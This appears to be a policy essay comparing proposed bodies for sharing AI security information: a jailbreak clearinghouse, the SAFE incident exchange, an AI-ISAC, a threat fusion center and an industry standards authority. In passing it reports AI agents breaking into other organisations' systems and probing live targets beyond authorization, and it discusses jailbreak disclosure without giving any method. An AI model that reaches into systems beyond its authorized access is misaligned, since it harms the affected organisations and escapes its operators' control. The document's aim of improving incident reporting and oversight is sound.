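Under the contract alone, A might fix its model within two weeks while B and C stay exposed until somebody else finds the same method. A could keep quiet without being malicious, because telling B would mean admitting that A's own safeguards had failed, and A gains nothing when a rival's model becomes safer. The Forum makes it easier for A to tell B, because the members have already settled the legal terms. But the vendor can't check whether A has done so, and C still doesn't know about the method.

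The clearinghouse does best because its staff can run the method on all three models, which the vendor couldn't. But developers can free-ride. If the three are meant to split a $90,000 bounty and C refuses, A and B pay $45,000 each instead of $30,000, and C gets the warning for free. VirusTotal could cut off free-riders because the security companies that lost its verdicts were the ones harmed. Cutting off C would harm the people at risk from the pathogen, so the clearinghouse would have to warn C anyway and perhaps announce that C doesn't pay. If C never fixed the flaw, the clearinghouse could do little more than announce that too, because publishing the method would help attackers.

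A clearinghouse doesn't help if the vendor's contract forbids it to report. The contract could include a clause that lets the vendor report any flaw that might affect other developers to the clearinghouse, two days after telling its client. The client would give up less than it seems. If three developers each have a vendor that finds one shared jailbreak a year, each developer gives away one warning and receives two. But a small vendor can't insist on the clause when its client can hire someone else, so the clause would probably have to come from a common standard such as AEF-1, or from a law.

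### Four proposed bodies

Nobody has yet built the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed. Industry groups, policy researchers and the US government have put forward four other bodies:

| Body | Main backers | Who is missing | Do outside vendors get a seat? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as of August 2026 | Yes, under the draft |
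| AI-ISAC | The White House and several policy researchers | Depends on the version | Not specified |
| AI threat fusion center | Policy researchers | Companies have not signed up to a particular plan | The case for it is about governments and developers |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta and most open-weight developers | Undecided, but it would certify auditors |

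### SAFE, the incident exchange

SAFE is the most detailed of the four. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped write the draft, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published for comment on August 4. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a way to learn from incidents without blame or enforcement.

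The draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) would require members to report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. A member would warn the affected organization as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

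Anthropic's July incidents would have qualified, even though its models were supposed to be attacking simulations. Under the draft, a belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident but "does not remove the duty to report it". The three-developer jailbreak would probably not qualify, because no AI system broke into anything. So SAFE would suit lessons about agents and test systems, but it would change little about how jailbreaks are reported.

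Near misses may be the most useful information to share. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, yet other organizations running similar systems need to know about it. He also argued that existing disclosure systems don't fit agents, since there is often no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have had.

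SAFE's backers compare it with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others send confidential reports of close calls. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Axios points out that SAFE offers no such safe harbor. An Nvidia executive also compared an agent's logs with a flight recorder. But in the United States, flight recorders are mostly evidence for the National Transportation Safety Board, whose accident investigations are compulsory. The draft calls for companies to provide both candid reports and flight-recorder-style evidence, but gives them little legal protection in return. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback", though this is more plausible for companies whose own models haven't broken into anyone's network.

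THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists independent security researchers and evaluation providers among the proposed members. Reviewers would examine vendors' work too, asking whether an evaluation partner had invalidated the controls a developer was relying on. Such a review could have helped Irregular and Anthropic. Some of the draft's possible recommendations closely fit their case, including blocking network connections by default and having someone independent check that a test system is isolated.

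By early August the alliance included Intel, Visa and BlackRock, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Anthropic and OpenAI had the incidents that prompted the effort. An exchange without them would mostly collect reports from companies that use AI agents.

Their absence doesn't seem to come from a quarrel with the Linux Foundation. According to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, all three back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates fixes for flaws in open-source software. They may have been wary of a body led by Nvidia, or of its support for open models. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI", which is awkward for companies that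 sell closed ones. Nvidia handed control of the alliance to the foundation in September, which addresses the worry about Nvidia's leadership but not the one about open models.

### An ISAC for AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to lead an information sharing and analysis center for AI. Supporters of the idea disagree about whom a center should serve. The plan's center would serve sectors that use AI, such as power and banking, while *AI Integrity* proposes one for frontier developers, largely because spies or insiders might secretly alter a model. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a center for developers, major deployers and governments, and leaves open whether industry or government should run it.

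A power company needs to know how attackers are using AI against power companies, while an AI developer needs to know who is trying to poison its training data. A single center that sent every warning to both would repeat the mistake of CISA's automated feed, where most warnings are irrelevant to most participants. The department that would run the center also runs that feed, which is a reason to doubt that the center would do better. MS-ISAC lost federal funding in 2025, which is a reason not to let the center depend on an annual budget.

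Outside evaluators and safeguard builders don't clearly belong to any of the three versions. This is a little surprising for *AI Security Priorities*, since staff from Irregular helped write it.

### How experts ranked the options

*AI Security Priorities* also contains the nearest thing to a field-wide vote on these ideas. Researchers from Irregular and the policy institute RAND invited 30 experts to early interviews, and five accepted. The interviews led to a list of 60 possible projects. Then 14 people from industry, government and civil society met at a workshop, added more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

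*cost-effectiveness* = *importance* / (*effort* × (*existing efforts* + 1))

The "+ 1" counts the new project, which shares the credit with those already under way. If three groups are working on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the value.

In the final lists, "information and incident sharing" came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. But this entry is a merger of three projects with very different scores:

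| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government shares intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A body for sharing information, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The second-place rank for importance comes from the government telling developers about threats, and the high rank for cost-effectiveness comes from writing protocols. An ISAC, the project people usually have in mind, scores about a seventh as high as the protocols on cost-effectiveness. The experts rated the ISAC slightly more important, so its lower score comes from the formula's denominator, which works out to be eight or nine times as large. This means an ISAC would take more effort, more groups are already working on one, or both. If the scores are right, a body like SAFE should finish its reporting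 rules before anyone spends heavily on a new center.

The scores are rough. The researchers converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. With 14 voters, changing one 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by 6.4 points, and two such changes would have put the ISAC ahead of government intelligence sharing. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks, which they acknowledge may have skewed the results.

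Irregular sells testing and auditing, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand the company's market. It doesn't list information sharing among those recommendations, so the conflict is less of a worry here than for the paper's advice on red-teaming. A bigger limitation is that none of the three projects specifically addresses what developers should share with outside vendors, and the workshop didn't rank that question.

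### The AI threat fusion center

A fusion center brings staff from several organizations together to combine what they know. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman argues for one devoted to AI threats. She used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction.

She calls the Fable 5 shutdown a "pickup game", in which officials and Anthropic made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared facts. Her main worry is biology. Companies and agencies already have channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, which are common, but they have no equivalent for biological threats. The government's knowledge of how hostile groups seek biological weapons is highly classified, so a developer that finds a suspicious conversation about a pathogen can't tell whether it resembles anything a real weapons program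 has done.

Hersman cites similar proposals from three think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the other two want governments to share more with developers.

This is the best case for a government intermediary, because nobody else has the information and only a few developers need it. The case for companies sending information to the government is weaker. Officials responded to Amazon's warning in June with controls that took Fable 5 offline, which gives companies a reason not to share warnings. American states and cities also had mixed results with the dozens of fusion centers they set up after the September 11 attacks to share intelligence on terrorism. In 2012 a Senate investigation found that the reports Homeland Security staff sent from these centers were often late and of poor quality, and that most had nothing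 to do with terrorism. An AI center would have a narrower subject and fewer members, which should help.

Outside biosecurity groups would be useful in such a center, since they may understand a flagged conversation better than the developer or the intelligence officer. Their staff would need security clearances, which a small non-profit may struggle to get without a government sponsor.

### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

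Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI confirmed in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

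The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would write rules about sharing information rather than serve primarily as a place to share it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would cover pre-release tests and incident reporting by companies, and would accredit their auditors. The working group is still debating whether the authority should test models itself, which might duplicate CAISI's work. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says some members think CAISI lacks the resources to do enough testing.

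The companies modeled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA has power because federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. 李 reports that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The plan has FINRA's structure but no law like the one that makes brokers obey FINRA, and the companies haven't said how they would enforce the rules.

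Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the founders will write rules that shut out competitors, particularly open-model developers. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating a new one. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

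Certification matters most to outside vendors. An accreditor would help clients tell good evaluators from bad ones, which they can't easily do now. But if the companies under audit control the accreditor, they decide who is allowed to audit them. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, though the working group hasn't approached everyone on its list. Her appointment would give evaluators a voice, but METR also tests the three companies' models and would have to explain how it kept advising and testing separate. The certificates will probably come too late for the first audits, because the companies' accord with the White House requires them to hire an auditor by December 31.

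### Small circles or wide ones

Supporters of small groups argue that people speak frankly only to those they trust. CARO's members could veto a newcomer, and FS-ISAC keeps regulators out of its channels for a similar reason. Information is also less likely to leak when fewer people receive it. Supporters of broad or compulsory schemes reply that a trusted group tends to leave out those who most need the information, such as developer C. Voluntary groups may also work hardest on problems that cost their members money, as the Frontier Model Forum's members did with distillation.

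Both sides' arguments are stronger than their evidence. The Forum has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how frank its members are, and CISA's feed, the best-documented broad scheme, had too many other problems to be a fair test of broad sharing.

A body can resolve part of the disagreement by deciding separately who can report and who can receive. A jailbreak clearinghouse could accept reports from anyone in the world, which has little downside, but send each one to only three companies to limit the danger of leaks. Misuse data needs the opposite arrangement, because only a few companies have the records but many could use a warning drawn from them. Lessons from incidents like Anthropic's can go to almost everyone, since telling people to check their network settings helps attackers very little.

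Whether reporting should be mandatory is harder to settle. Companies have reasons to hide their worst incidents, so a purely voluntary scheme will probably miss the ones that matter most. But lawyers write the reports that companies are required to file, so those reports are likely to be less candid. Aviation separates mandatory from voluntary reporting, and AI could do the same if regulators required reports of serious harm and a law protected voluntary reports of near misses. SAFE's draft combines both in one scheme, and its backers may have to separate them to persuade the leading developers to join.

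None of these structures suits open-weight models well. If a jailbreak works on a model that thousands of companies have downloaded, the developer can't fix their copies, and each company has to add its own filter. Thousands of recipients can't keep a secret, so an embargo would only delay the warning. At best, a clearinghouse could give the largest hosting companies a few days' notice, then publish a filter that blocks the jailbreak without revealing the method.
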